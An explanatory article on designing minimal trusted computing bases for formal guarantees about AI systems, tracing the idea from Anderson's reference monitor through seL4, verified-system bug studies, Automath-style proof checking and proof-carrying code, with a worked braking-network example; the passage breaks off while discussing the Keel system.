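# Designing a minimal trusted computing base for AI verification

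## What is a trusted computing base, and why should it be small?

The trusted computing base of a computer system is everything that must be right for a guarantee about that system to hold. By 1979, security engineers were using the term for the parts of an operating system that keep users from accessing data they have no right to see. Researchers who check mathematical proofs by computer later adopted it, because a machine-checked proof also depends on things it does not cover, such as the program that checks it.

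Any mathematical guarantee about an AI system also has a trusted computing base (trusted base for short). For example, suppose a small neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, decides when a car brakes. It receives the car's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and outputs "brake" or "do not brake". Its makers want a guarantee that the car will not hit the obstacle, so they prove that the network outputs "brake" whenever the obstacle is less than ten metres away. The car can still crash if the program that checked the proof has a bug, or if ten metres is too short a distance to stop in at the car's speed. The checking program and the ten-metre rule are therefore both part of the guarantee's trusted base.

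### What "trusted" means

In security, a component is trusted if its failure can break the guarantee, whether or not it deserves trust. It is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will not fail. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, traced how engineers distinguished the two words in the 1980s and how later writers blurred the distinction. He summarizes trusted components as "those that can hurt you" and says that trusted computing bases require trust rather than guarantee it. *Metamath Zero* (2019), a paper about a very small proof checker, suggests "correctness-critical" as more accurate, but keeps "trusted" because everyone uses it.

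A proof checker is trusted as soon as someone relies on its result, even if nobody has reviewed it. The text editor used to write the proof is untrusted, however reliable it is, because a bug in it could at worst corrupt the proof and cause the checker to reject it.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a trusted computing base is older than the term. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James Anderson (1972) reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how one computer could serve people with different security clearances at the same time. The Air Force had mostly avoided the problem by clearing every user of a machine for the most secret data on it, so that it only had to worry about outsiders. A machine shared by people with different clearances also had to withstand malicious users who had legitimate accounts and could write and run programs.

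Testing could not show that a system was safe from such a user. Teams of friendly attackers had succeeded in every known attempt on the systems of the day, and Anderson pointed out that even a failed attack would leave the system's security unknown.

The panel favoured a design built around a reference monitor, an abstract guard that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of permitted uses. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted actions (read, write, execute) in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that put the monitor into practice:

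- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the guard can disable it.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

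Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that restriction. If the whole operating system counted as the monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken through it. Anderson also listed the assumptions behind the monitor: correct identification of users, physical security, protected communication lines and working hardware.

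### From security kernel to trusted computing base

During the 1970s engineers built security kernels, operating-system cores meant to implement the reference monitor. *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a specification written at the MITRE Corporation for the Defense Department, used the new term for all the access control mechanisms of an operating system. Nibaldi restated Anderson's requirements as completeness, self-protection and verifiability, and explained that if a base meets them, proving it correct is enough to show that the whole system is secure, because the base contains every security mechanism. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, credits the concept to a 1981 paper by John Rushby, but Nibaldi's specification is two years older.

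Rushby worried that a trusted base could grow while its kernel stayed small. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), he gave the example of a program that queues documents for a printer. The program had to run at the highest classification to read everyone's documents, but the kernel barred programs from altering files classified below their own level, so it could not delete those documents after printing them. Designers therefore exempted the program from the rule. Each exemption created a "trusted process", and the trusted base became the kernel plus all the trusted processes. Designers then had to verify the combination, but Rushby observed that nobody had a formal account of what they needed to prove.

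He proposed a kernel that does less, called a separation kernel. It makes a single processor behave like a set of separate computers, one for each component of the system, joined only by the cables that the design allows. No component can detect the difference. The kernel enforces no security policy of its own. The few components with a security task have their own rules, and engineers can verify each of them apart from the kernel. One working example, built at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England, occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including data. Its designers kept it that small by omitting scheduling and virtual memory management and by not letting devices write to memory directly.

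An encryption device in the same paper shows how much the arrangement can reduce the trusted software. The device must encrypt a user's data before sending it to the network, but it has to send addressing information unencrypted. The software on the user's side was too large to verify, so the designers placed a small program, the censor, on the unencrypted line to check that whatever passed had the form of legitimate addressing information. The censor is the only software in the four components that performs a security-critical task. Some data could still leak, but Rushby judged that a fairly simple censor could keep leakage to an acceptable level.

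The Defense Department turned the idea into a standard, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, better known as the Orange Book. It appeared on 15 August 1983, and the department adopted it with a few changes in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals*. The Orange Book defines a trusted computing base as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. Correct enforcement depends only on those mechanisms and on administrators entering the right settings, such as each user's clearance.

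For the lower ratings in the Orange Book, the trusted base could be as large as the whole operating system, and confidence in it came mainly from tests. The second-highest class, B3, required developers to satisfy all of Anderson's requirements, exclude code not needed to enforce the policy, and put significant engineering effort into keeping the rest simple. But in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) still found that security kernels in practice tended to be "rather large, complex, and unstructured".

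*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives the definition closest to the needs of proof checking. It describes the trusted base as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", and distinguishes it from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. For example, deciding whether to grant a request on a network may require searching databases on many distant machines. Once the search has gathered the evidence, a very simple algorithm can check that the evidence justifies access. Only that algorithm and the encryption it relies on need to be trusted.

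Lampson and colleagues then corrected their definition slightly, because untrusted parts can do some harm. If those parts fail, the system may refuse a request that it should have granted, but it will not grant one that it should have refused. They called such a system "fail-secure".

### Proofs and the programs that check them

A formal proof is a list of statements in a fixed symbolic language. Each statement is an axiom (a statement accepted without proof), an assumption of the case at hand, or the result of applying one of a few fixed rules to earlier statements. One common rule, modus ponens, allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". In ordinary words, the end of a proof about the braking network might run:

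1. The obstacle is less than ten metres away. (assumption)
2. If the obstacle is less than ten metres away, the network's score is above zero. (shown earlier, by arithmetic on the network's numbers)
3. The score is above zero. (from 1 and 2)
4. If the score is above zero, the network outputs "brake". (definition of the network)
5. The network outputs "brake". (from 3 and 4)

To check line 3, a program compares line 1 with the first half of line 2, and line 3 with the second half. This comparison doesn't depend on what the lines say about cars or networks. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects finished proofs in this way. It is sound if, whenever it accepts a proof of a statement S, S is true in every situation in which its axioms are true. A sound checker may still reject good proofs, so it can be fail-secure in the sense of Lampson and colleagues, meaning that its errors create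 extra work but never a false guarantee.

The specification is the statement that the engineers set out to prove, here that the network brakes for any obstacle within ten metres. A checker cannot detect whether the specification is the right one. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of a faulty definition of integer multiplication. The checker will accept a correct proof about the faulty operation, and readers will mistake the result for a theorem about multiplication.

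Most people write formal proofs with a proof assistant, a large program such as Lean or Rocq that fills in steps and searches for arguments. Only one part of the program, the kernel, decides whether a proof is accepted. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) describes the kernel as a well-delimited and relatively simple part that rechecks every proof produced outside it. If a bug in the surrounding automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

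### Finding an answer and checking it

This division of labour works because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. For example, a program that looks for a factor of 8,051 by trying the primes in order fails with 22 of them, from 2 to 79, before it reaches 83 and finds that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone given the pair (83, 97) can confirm with one multiplication that 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The pair is a certificate, data supplied with an answer so that a checker can confirm it.

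The checker catches wrong answers caused by a fault in the searching program. If the search reports 83 and 87, the multiplication gives 7,221 and the checker rejects the answer. But a fault in the multiplication could make the checker accept a false answer. The trusted base therefore includes the multiplier but not the search, even though the search does nearly all the computation.

Some answers don't have such a short certificate. A pair of factors can't show that 8,053 is prime, because that is a claim about every possible factor. Similarly, a single distance and speed can show that the braking network fails to brake when it should, but showing that it never fails requires an argument that covers all distances and speeds at once.

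Anderson's study already contained a version of the idea. The panel wanted compilers used to build security software to be certified free of hidden trapdoors, or their output to be checked independently. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), a recent mathematical example, describes programs that search for infinite algebraic structures in which one law holds and another fails. The trusted base consists of the Lean kernel, the official statement of each problem and the permitted axioms. The search programs can miss a structure or write a file that Lean rejects, but they cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. *ProofSketcher* (2026) applies the same division to a language model, which proposes proof steps and stays entirely outside the trusted base.

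### Anderson's requirements in a proof checker

All three requirements carry over from the reference monitor to a proof checker. "Always invoked" now means that nothing counts as a theorem until the kernel has accepted it. In the work behind *Trace-Tree Magmas*, the search program could mark its own result as valid, but the mark counted only if there was a matching record of acceptance from the official Lean check. A reference monitor has to act on every access for as long as the computer runs, whereas a proof checker can run once, before the car leaves the factory. One check is enough only if the network in the car is the one the proof describes. If engineers retrain the network, its numbers change and they need a new proof.

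"Tamper-proof" means that nothing outside the checker can change its verdict, whether by malice or by accident. The usual threat is the rest of the proof assistant. *Metamath Zero* gives the example of a kernel written in C++, where certain programming errors leave the program's behaviour undefined. Such an error anywhere in the proof assistant can corrupt the whole run, including the kernel. The paper's solution is to run the kernel as a separate process, so that the operating system keeps other code out of its memory.

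According to *QED at Large*, trust in a formal proof reduces to trust in the program that checks it, and that program's source code can be compact and readable. A compact checker also takes less work to write a second time. A second checker, written independently, adds confidence in the same proofs because it is less likely to have the same bugs as the first.

### Why size matters, and why line count misleads

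A mistake in any line of trusted code could make the guarantee false, so a shorter program has fewer places where this can happen. It is also easier to review properly. A small group can read a few thousand lines closely and argue about each one, which is not feasible with the 300,000 instructions of GCOS III. The English separation kernel was at most about a fortieth the size of GCOS III, though it also did far less.

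Line count is still only a rough guide to how much there is to trust. The Orange Book reinterpreted Anderson's "small enough" as requiring sufficiently simple organisation, and Rushby's work shows why that matters. When his kernel switches from one component to another, it must save the first component's registers and load the second's. This operation is short and plainly safe, but the standard verification method of the time could not handle it, because that method forbade any single operation from touching both components' data.

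The count can also leave out code that matters. A thousand-line kernel inside a large C++ program can be trusted only if all the code around it is free of certain errors, so the count should include the whole program. *Metamath Zero* also counts the code that displays a theorem on the screen as trusted, since a reader who sees the wrong statement will believe the wrong thing. Moving a function out of the kernel, as the designers did with the print program, shortens the kernel but doesn't shrink the trusted base if the guarantee still depends on that function.

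A proof rests on more than code. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) separates a trusted code base, the implementation of the proof assistant, from a trusted theory base, the logic and axioms that it implements. If two axioms contradict each other, then in ordinary logic every statement has a proof, including the statement that the car always brakes in time. Even a checker with no bugs would accept that proof, however short the checker was.

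## What must be true for a guarantee about an AI system to hold?

The ten-metre rule for the braking network covers only the network's outputs, but passengers care whether the car stops in time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, a specification and a verifier to make AI safe. The paper points out that a proof about outcomes needs the world model, which formally describes how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, engineers can only prove things about inputs and outputs.

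From here on, the braking example has a stronger guarantee: the car stops before it reaches any obstacle that its sensors report. The guarantee has the form "system C meets specification S in world model W". C is the network together with the software that passes its output to the brakes. S is the requirement that the car stops in time. W consists of five statements:

- The sensors give the car's true speed and the obstacle's true distance, and they report every obstacle before it is closer than 50 metres.
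- Obstacles stand still.
- The car never drives faster than 25 metres per second (90 km/h).
- When an obstacle comes within the distance at which the car has to brake, at most 0.2 seconds pass before the brakes act at full force, and the car does not speed up in that time.
- The brakes then reduce the speed by at least 8 metres per second every second, until the car stands still.

A car moving at v metres per second travels at most 0.2v metres before the brakes act, and at most v²/16 metres while they stop it. The network therefore has to output "brake" once the obstacle is 0.2v + v²/16 metres away. This distance is 29 metres at 20 metres per second and about 44 metres at top speed, so the sensors always report the obstacle early enough. The proof has to show that, for every permitted speed, the network outputs "brake" whenever the obstacle is within this distance, and that the car then stops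 in time.

"C meets S in W" means that S is true in every course of events that W allows when C controls the brakes. If W(C) is the set of those courses of events, then S(w) holds for all w in W(C). If two statements in W contradict each other, W(C) is empty, so even a network that never brakes meets S because there is no course of events in which S is false. The engineers can rule out such a contradiction by describing one course of events that satisfies all of W.

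The theorem is about formulas, so it can be true even when the guarantee about the car is false. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second. A car that comes within 29 metres of an obstacle at 20 metres per second and then brakes will hit it at about 12 metres per second (44 km/h). The guarantee is then false, but the theorem is still true because W does not allow wet roads.

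### The inventory

The table lists the parts of the braking guarantee's trusted base, with one possible fault for each part and the kinds of evidence that can support it.

| Part | What the engineers assume | A fault that makes the guarantee false | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Everything that happens on the road is something W allows | The road is wet and the brakes are weaker than W requires | Measurement of brakes, sensors and delays; road tests |
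| Specification | The formula for S means what people take it to mean | The formula counts the car as stopped below 2 metres per second | Reading; tests on sample cases; proofs of what follows from S |
| Axioms | The axioms do not contradict each other | An engineer adds a false axiom about rounding, and every statement becomes provable | Reading; long use, for standard axioms |
| Checker | It never accepts a proof of a false statement | A bug lets through a proof that omits a range of speeds | Proof; reading; tests with faulty proofs; an independent checker |
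| Translation into logic | The formal description of C behaves as C does | The description uses exact numbers but the program rounds them, so near the limit the program does not brake | Proof; tests that compare the two |
| Match with the deployed system | The car runs the network that the proof describes | An update installs a retrained network without a new proof | Comparison of the installed file with the verified one |
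| Compiler and runtime | The machine code does what the source code prescribes, with enough memory and time | The compiler removes a comparison that it wrongly considers unnecessary | Proof; tests |
| Hardware | Processor, memory and wiring work as their makers describe | A worn memory chip changes one of the network's numbers | Measurement; tests; proof, for the design of a chip only |
| Human review | Reviewers understood what they approved | A reviewer takes a sensor reading in feet for metres | A second reader; tests with planted errors |

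A proof can support an assumption only if both things the assumption connects have formal descriptions. Source code and machine code can be described formally, so engineers can prove that a compiler correctly translated one into the other. But the world model connects formulas with a physical road, and the specification connects a formula with somebody's intention, so people have to check those connections by measuring, testing and reading.

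Human review has its own row because several other rows depend on it. If the same engineer writes the world model and approves the specification, a single misunderstanding about units can affect both.

### The published assumptions of seL4

Few projects have stated their assumptions as openly as seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave only as its abstract specification allows. Their proof assumes only that the compiler, the assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor), the boot code, the cache management and the hardware are correct.

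The seL4 Foundation now lists the assumptions behind its kernel's proofs on a web page, *What the Proofs Assume*. They include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of boot code. Another assumption concerns direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver for such a device could overwrite the kernel, so the driver needs its own proof. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the hardware model, so a program can still learn something from how long operations take. The Foundation separately lists the consistency of the logic and the correctness of the proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, but considers the other assumptions much more likely to cause problems.

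The compiler was the largest item removed from the list of assumptions. Earlier testing had found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers, and even a compiler without defects might interpret C differently from the proof. The team considered CompCert, a C compiler with its own proof of correctness, but it might still have interpreted C differently. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein instead checked the compiler's output for this one program. They started from the logical description of the C code used in the existing proofs. A tool derived a logical description of what the compiled kernel's 11,736 machine instructions do, using a formal model of the ARM processor. The team converted both descriptions into a common language of simple steps and used two SMT solvers, programs that search for answers to logical and numerical problems,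 to show that the descriptions matched.

A wrong translation by the compiler would now show up as a mismatch. The check also made it unnecessary to trust the program that had read the C code into Isabelle/HOL. Even if that program had misread a line, the machine code would still have to match the misread version, which is the version the proofs are about. But Sewell and colleagues added the ARM model and their own tools to the trusted base, and the seL4 Foundation acknowledges that the two solvers offer less assurance than Isabelle/HOL. The check also covered all the verified functions only at a lower optimisation setting, which made system calls 15 to 20% slower.

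Heiser (2021) announced the same result for 64-bit RISC-V processors in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. On processors without such a check, the compiler must still be trusted.

Murray and Sewell (2013) reported that users no longer had to trust the abstract specification either, because other proofs had shown that a kernel that follows it prevents programs from changing or reading data without permission. Users can therefore rely on those security properties without studying the whole specification, but they still have to trust the properties' formal definitions. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that this cannot change because people's expectations of a specification are informal, so nobody can prove that it has every property they expect.

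Andronick (2018), in *seL4 & Family*, left the compiler off the list of assumptions but added "DMA off or trusted" and "secure configuration", which the 2009 summary did not name separately. The summary's hardware entry may have been meant to cover DMA, but a reader choosing a network card could easily have missed that.

Configuration matters because seL4 has many variants and the proofs cover only some of them. For example, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists two ARMv7 boards. The proofs for one board cover the kernel's security properties and machine code, while those for the other cover only the correctness of the C code. Heiser also notes that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. According to Heiser, the electric-car maker NIO has used seL4 since its ONVO L60 of 2024. A car built on seL4 has a verified kernel only if its makers chose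 a configuration that the proofs cover.

Recent bugs in seL4 are consistent with the published limits of its proofs. The security fixes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) all concerned configurations or parts of the kernel without proofs. However, one fix in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* was for a bug that affected verified configurations. A program could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use, because the kernel did not check for this. The bug did not contradict the proofs, which explicitly assume that cache maintenance is correct. For the next release, the developers audited code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues they fixed.

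Some entries can't be removed without new hardware. Sison (2026) describes work on proving that seL4 prevents timing leaks. An earlier investigation found that the x86 and ARM processors it examined had no instruction for clearing much of the state a program leaves in the processor, so some leaks were impossible to close.

### Bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) investigated where verified software fails in practice. It examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent, given certain assumptions about the network and the machines.

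The researchers read the code and specifications, worked out what assumptions the verified parts relied on, and tried to violate them. They wrote a program that duplicated and reordered network messages, cut disk writes short and produced spurious errors from the operating system. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the tools around the verifier, and two were in specifications. They found no mistakes in the protocols themselves, although they spent more than eight months looking.

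Many of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the system around the verified code. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its programmers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi deleted its saved copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between destroyed both. In another case, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory when one machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function computed the right result, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

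IronFleet's tools had a fault that could invalidate any proof. A script ran the verifier on each file but read its output only as far as the line that gave the number of errors. If the underlying solver crashed, that line showed zero errors and the crash was reported on the next line, which the script didn't read. The solver supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible library files, so the script accepted every program, even one that asserted a falsehood. This violated Anderson's requirement that the check must always be invoked, since the solver never ran.

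IronFleet's specification had a gap. The system filtered out duplicate requests so that a request sent twice would be carried out only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the filter off, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include filtering. A user who expected the proof to cover filtering would still have misunderstood the guarantee.

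The connecting code, specifications and scripts typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of a trusted base that also included an operating system and a verifier. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the pattern to redundancy. A mistake in verified code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it, whereas one mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a failure. But they did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so the study does not show how often those parts fail. Three prototypes are also a small sample.

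The braking network's equivalent of the shim layer is the code that reads the sensors and passes the network's output to the brakes. This code may be much smaller than the network, but it needs at least as much testing.

### Testing an inventory for gaps

Engineers can use the definition of a trusted base to test an inventory. They deliberately break a part of the car, or of the process that produced the proof. If the guarantee is now false but every check still passes, that part belongs to the trusted base, and an inventory that omits it is incomplete.

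If an engineer changes the network's weights before the proof so that it never brakes, the proof fails. The training program can therefore stay off the inventory. If the engineer makes the same change after the proof, in the file that the factory installs, no check fails, so the factory's copying process has to be on the inventory, under the match with the deployed system. If the sensor software reports distances in feet instead of metres, the obstacle seems more than three times as far away as it is, and the car brakes too late. No check fails in this case either, so the inventory must also include the sensor software.

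Fonseca and colleagues automated one version of this test. Their tool disables pieces of a program at random and reruns the verifier. On three functions in IronFleet, it needed on average 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to produce a version that no longer filtered out duplicates but still passed. They also gave the verifier tasks that it should reject, which exposed the faulty script. The same approach works on the braking example. A network that always brakes meets S because the car never moves and so hits nothing. If the makers also promise that the car will not stop on an empty road, S is incomplete.

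Engineers can also test the inventory against failures in use. Each failure should fall under an entry, as the cache crash in seL4 did. If one fits no entry, the engineers had relied on something without knowing it.

These tests can find gaps, but they cannot show that none remain. A program can check the formal part of an inventory more thoroughly, by listing every axiom that a proof uses and rejecting the proof if any of them is not on an approved list. But some assumptions never appear in the proof. In seL4, for example, the hardware that translates memory addresses can affect how the kernel reads its own memory, but the proof treats that memory as if it always behaved normally. The developers proved a set of conditions that they believed were enough to justify this. The seL4 Foundation says that readers have to trust the developers to have found all the conditions, because the proof does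 not guarantee that the set is complete.

Engineers cannot prove that a list of what can go wrong in the physical world is complete. For a braking car, they could prove that their list covers everything in a formal catalogue of failures, but they would need another catalogue to prove that the first was complete. They therefore cannot prove that a world model covers every future effect that matters for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues, who require this coverage, answer that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

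## How can a small program check a proof that a large one found?

Engineers can make one entry in the inventory, the checker, small enough to read in full if the proof assistant writes out every proof down to single applications of the logic's basic rules. A short program can then check the proof without any of the code that found it. The proof may fill several megabytes, but the program only has to check that each step follows one of a few rules. A proof assistant whose proofs can be checked this way satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, as defined in Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who stressed that formal proofs are an exception to the general unreliability of software.

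### Automath

De Bruijn conceived Automath in 1966. Dechesne and Nederpelt, in *N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his Road to Automath*, call it the earliest proof checker. In *A Survey of the Project Automath* (1980), de Bruijn explained that he wanted to write entire mathematical theories so precisely that a computer could verify them without understanding what they meant. Automath checked proofs but did not search for them, so the author had to justify every small step.

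An Automath text, or "book", is a sequence of lines, and the checker accepts a line only if it is correct given the lines before it. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) describes three kinds of line. An assumption line introduces a variable or a hypothesis. A definition line names something built from earlier material, and proofs take this form too. A primitive line introduces something, such as an axiom, without building it.

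According to *The design of Automath*, the system contains no logic, so each book written in it has to supply its own. Mathematicians who reject a common axiom can leave it out. The checker takes a book's primitive lines, such as its axioms, as given, so readers have to examine them. Most books have few primitive lines. The Automath translation of Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of analysis has more than a thousand lines, of which 26 are primitive.

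### A proof as a term

Many programming languages give every expression, or term, a type. For example, 7 has the type "integer", and a function that tests whether an integer is even has the type "integer → truth value". Before the program runs, a type checker confirms that every function receives an input of the right type.

Automath uses the same mechanism for proofs. A proposition is a type, and the terms of that type are its proofs, so "t : A" means "t is a proof of A". A proof of "A and B", written A ∧ B, is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B", written A → B, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

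Six rules are enough for "and" and "implies". They correspond to the rules of ordinary logic that Barendregt and Wiedijk list for these two words, with terms added.

| Rule | What the kernel needs | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | x : A is among the current assumptions | x : A |
| Pair | s : A and t : B | pair(s, t) : A ∧ B |
| First | t : A ∧ B | first(t) : A |
| Second | t : A ∧ B | second(t) : B |
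| Function | t : B, with the extra assumption x : A | (λx : A. t) : A → B |
| Application | f : A → B and s : A | f(s) : B |

The notation λx : A. t stands for the function that takes an input x of type A and returns t. Applying a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B, which is the rule of modus ponens.

Suppose a prover has to show that "A and B" implies "B and A", where A and B are any two propositions. It produces this term:

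λp : A ∧ B. pair(second(p), first(p))

The function takes a proof p of "A and B", splits it, and returns the two halves in the opposite order. A kernel checks the term against the statement (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A) as follows:

1. The term is a function whose input p has type A ∧ B. The kernel adds p : A ∧ B to the assumptions and examines the body, pair(second(p), first(p)).
2. The first part of the pair is second(p). By the Assumption rule, p has type A ∧ B, so by the Second rule, second(p) has type B.
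3. The other part is first(p). By the Assumption and First rules, it has type A.
4. By the Pair rule, the body has type B ∧ A.
5. By the Function rule, the whole term has type (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A), and the kernel drops the assumption about p.
6. The kernel compares this type with the statement. They are the same, so it accepts the proof.

If a bug in the prover had left the two halves in their original order, step 5 would have produced (A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and the comparison would have failed.

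Comparing types is harder in a real kernel because two statements can look different but mean the same by definition. Geuvers and Nederpelt give an example in which a proof that a set A is contained in a set B serves as a function. This works because "A is contained in B" is defined as "for every x, if x is in A then x is in B". The kernel has to expand the definition to check that the types match.

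### What the criterion guarantees

If the kernel applies the rules correctly, it accepts a term t as a proof of S only when the rules give t the type S. This holds for every t, whether it comes from a person, a search program or a random generator, so the prover stays outside the trusted base. Trusting the result still requires trusting the kernel and whatever runs it, the logic and its axioms, and people's reading of S.

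*Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) explains why the checker has to be simple. Engineers use tools to verify a complex product, then need more tools to verify those tools, and this stops only if the last tool is simple enough to need no other. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) emphasises that the system stores the whole proof, so an independent program can check it later, including one written by a sceptic who trusts none of the existing checkers.

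Some people use the term more loosely. Wiedijk applies it in *Proof Checking the Proof Checker* to any proof assistant in which only a small kernel needs to be trusted. That includes HOL Light, which uses its programming language's type system to protect its theorems and normally keeps no proofs for a second program to check.

### Pollack's two questions

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagines receiving computer files along with the claim that they contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He asks separately whether the files contain a proof in the stated logic and whether the theorem it proves is really Fermat's. A machine can answer the first question, but the second needs a person, as does any question about what a specification means.

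Pollack suggests reading a simple checker instead of the proof. This only saves work if the checker is shorter than the proofs it checks. J Moore, one of the creators of the prover NQTHM, once said that for years its code had been longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs. Pollack also recommends running the checker on different compilers and processors. He doesn't believe independent platforms would produce the same error, although a bug in the checker itself would appear on all of them.

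To understand what a checked theorem claims, readers need its statement, the assumptions that the proof uses, and every definition on which the statement depends, directly or through other definitions. They can skip the lemmas and any definitions that occur only inside the proof, because the checker has already checked those. The checker works on a data structure but people read text, so Pollack and *Metamath Zero* both count the program that translates between them as critical.

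Pollack was partly answering DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in 1979 that an ordinary proof gains credibility gradually as mathematicians examine it, whereas people can only accept a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack agreed about ordinary proofs but replied that independent checking lets mathematicians examine formal ones too. His answer is convincing for the first question, but for the second it relies on several people reading the same definitions carefully.

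In the braking example, those definitions include the world model, the formula for stopping in time and the network's weights. Nobody can judge the weights by reading them, so a program has to compare them with the installed file.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1997 George Necula applied the idea to software from untrusted sources. In his scheme, proof-carrying code, a supplier sends a machine-language program together with a proof that it is safe to run. The recipient's computer derives from the program a formula that is true only if the program obeys the safety policy, and checks the proof of that formula. The recipient does not have to trust the supplier or the supplier's compiler.

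The checker in such a system can be small while the trusted base is large. In *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, Wu, Appel and Stump counted about 26,000 trusted lines in one of Necula's systems. The proof checker had 1,400 lines, and the program that derived the formula to be proved had 23,000. A mistake in that program would produce a correct proof of the wrong formula. Another 700 lines were axioms about the types of data in the programs. Other researchers showed that one such axiom was unsound in SpecialJ, a system for Java programs based on Necula's work, so even a perfect checker could have approved an unsafe program.

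Andrew Appel's version, foundational proof-carrying code, removes the formula generator and the special axioms from the trusted base. The theorem is directly about machine instructions, and suppliers have to prove any rules about types from the basic axioms of logic and arithmetic. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) set out to build the smallest useful checker for programs that run on Sparc processors.

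They describe the state of the machine by its registers r and its memory m, and write (r, m) ↦ (r′, m′) if one instruction leads from the first state to the second. If the next instruction is illegal or would use memory outside the permitted range, the state has no successor. A state is safe if the program can never get stuck in this way:

safe(r, m) means: for every (r′, m′) reachable from (r, m), there is some (r″, m″) with (r′, m′) ↦ (r″, m″).

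The researchers described only part of the Sparc instruction set. The definition treats all other instructions as illegal, so an omission can lead to the rejection of a safe program but not to the approval of an unsafe one. The trusted base came to 2,668 lines:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Type checking and comparison of terms, in C | 167 |
| Parser, in C | 428 |
| Rest of the checker, in C | 208 |
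| Axioms and definitions of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Encoding and effects of Sparc instructions | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |

The six-rule check above is the first row, about 6% of the total. More than half the lines describe the processor. The parser is there for the reason Pollack gave. Without it, the axioms and definitions would have had to be in the checker's internal format, a graph of 22,270 nodes that nobody could read. Appel and colleagues also avoided software libraries, apart from two basic operating-system calls. They kept the checker small enough for people to examine its machine code, so that they would not have to trust a compiler.

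According to Wu and colleagues, a proof could be 1,000 times as large as the program it was about, which made the prototype impractical. They therefore let suppliers first send a set of proof rules, with a proof that the rules are sound. Each program then needs only a short record, because the checker can apply the rules itself. This change added only 244 lines of trusted code.

### Keel

A recent system uses proof-carrying code in Linux. Users can load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where an unsafe program could compromise the whole machine. The eBPF verifier therefore analyses each program first, but it rejects some safe ones. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes n bytes into an 800-byte space and then at most 800 − n bytes after them. The total cannot exceed 800, but the verifier records only that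 each amount is between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the total could be 1,600 and rejects the program.

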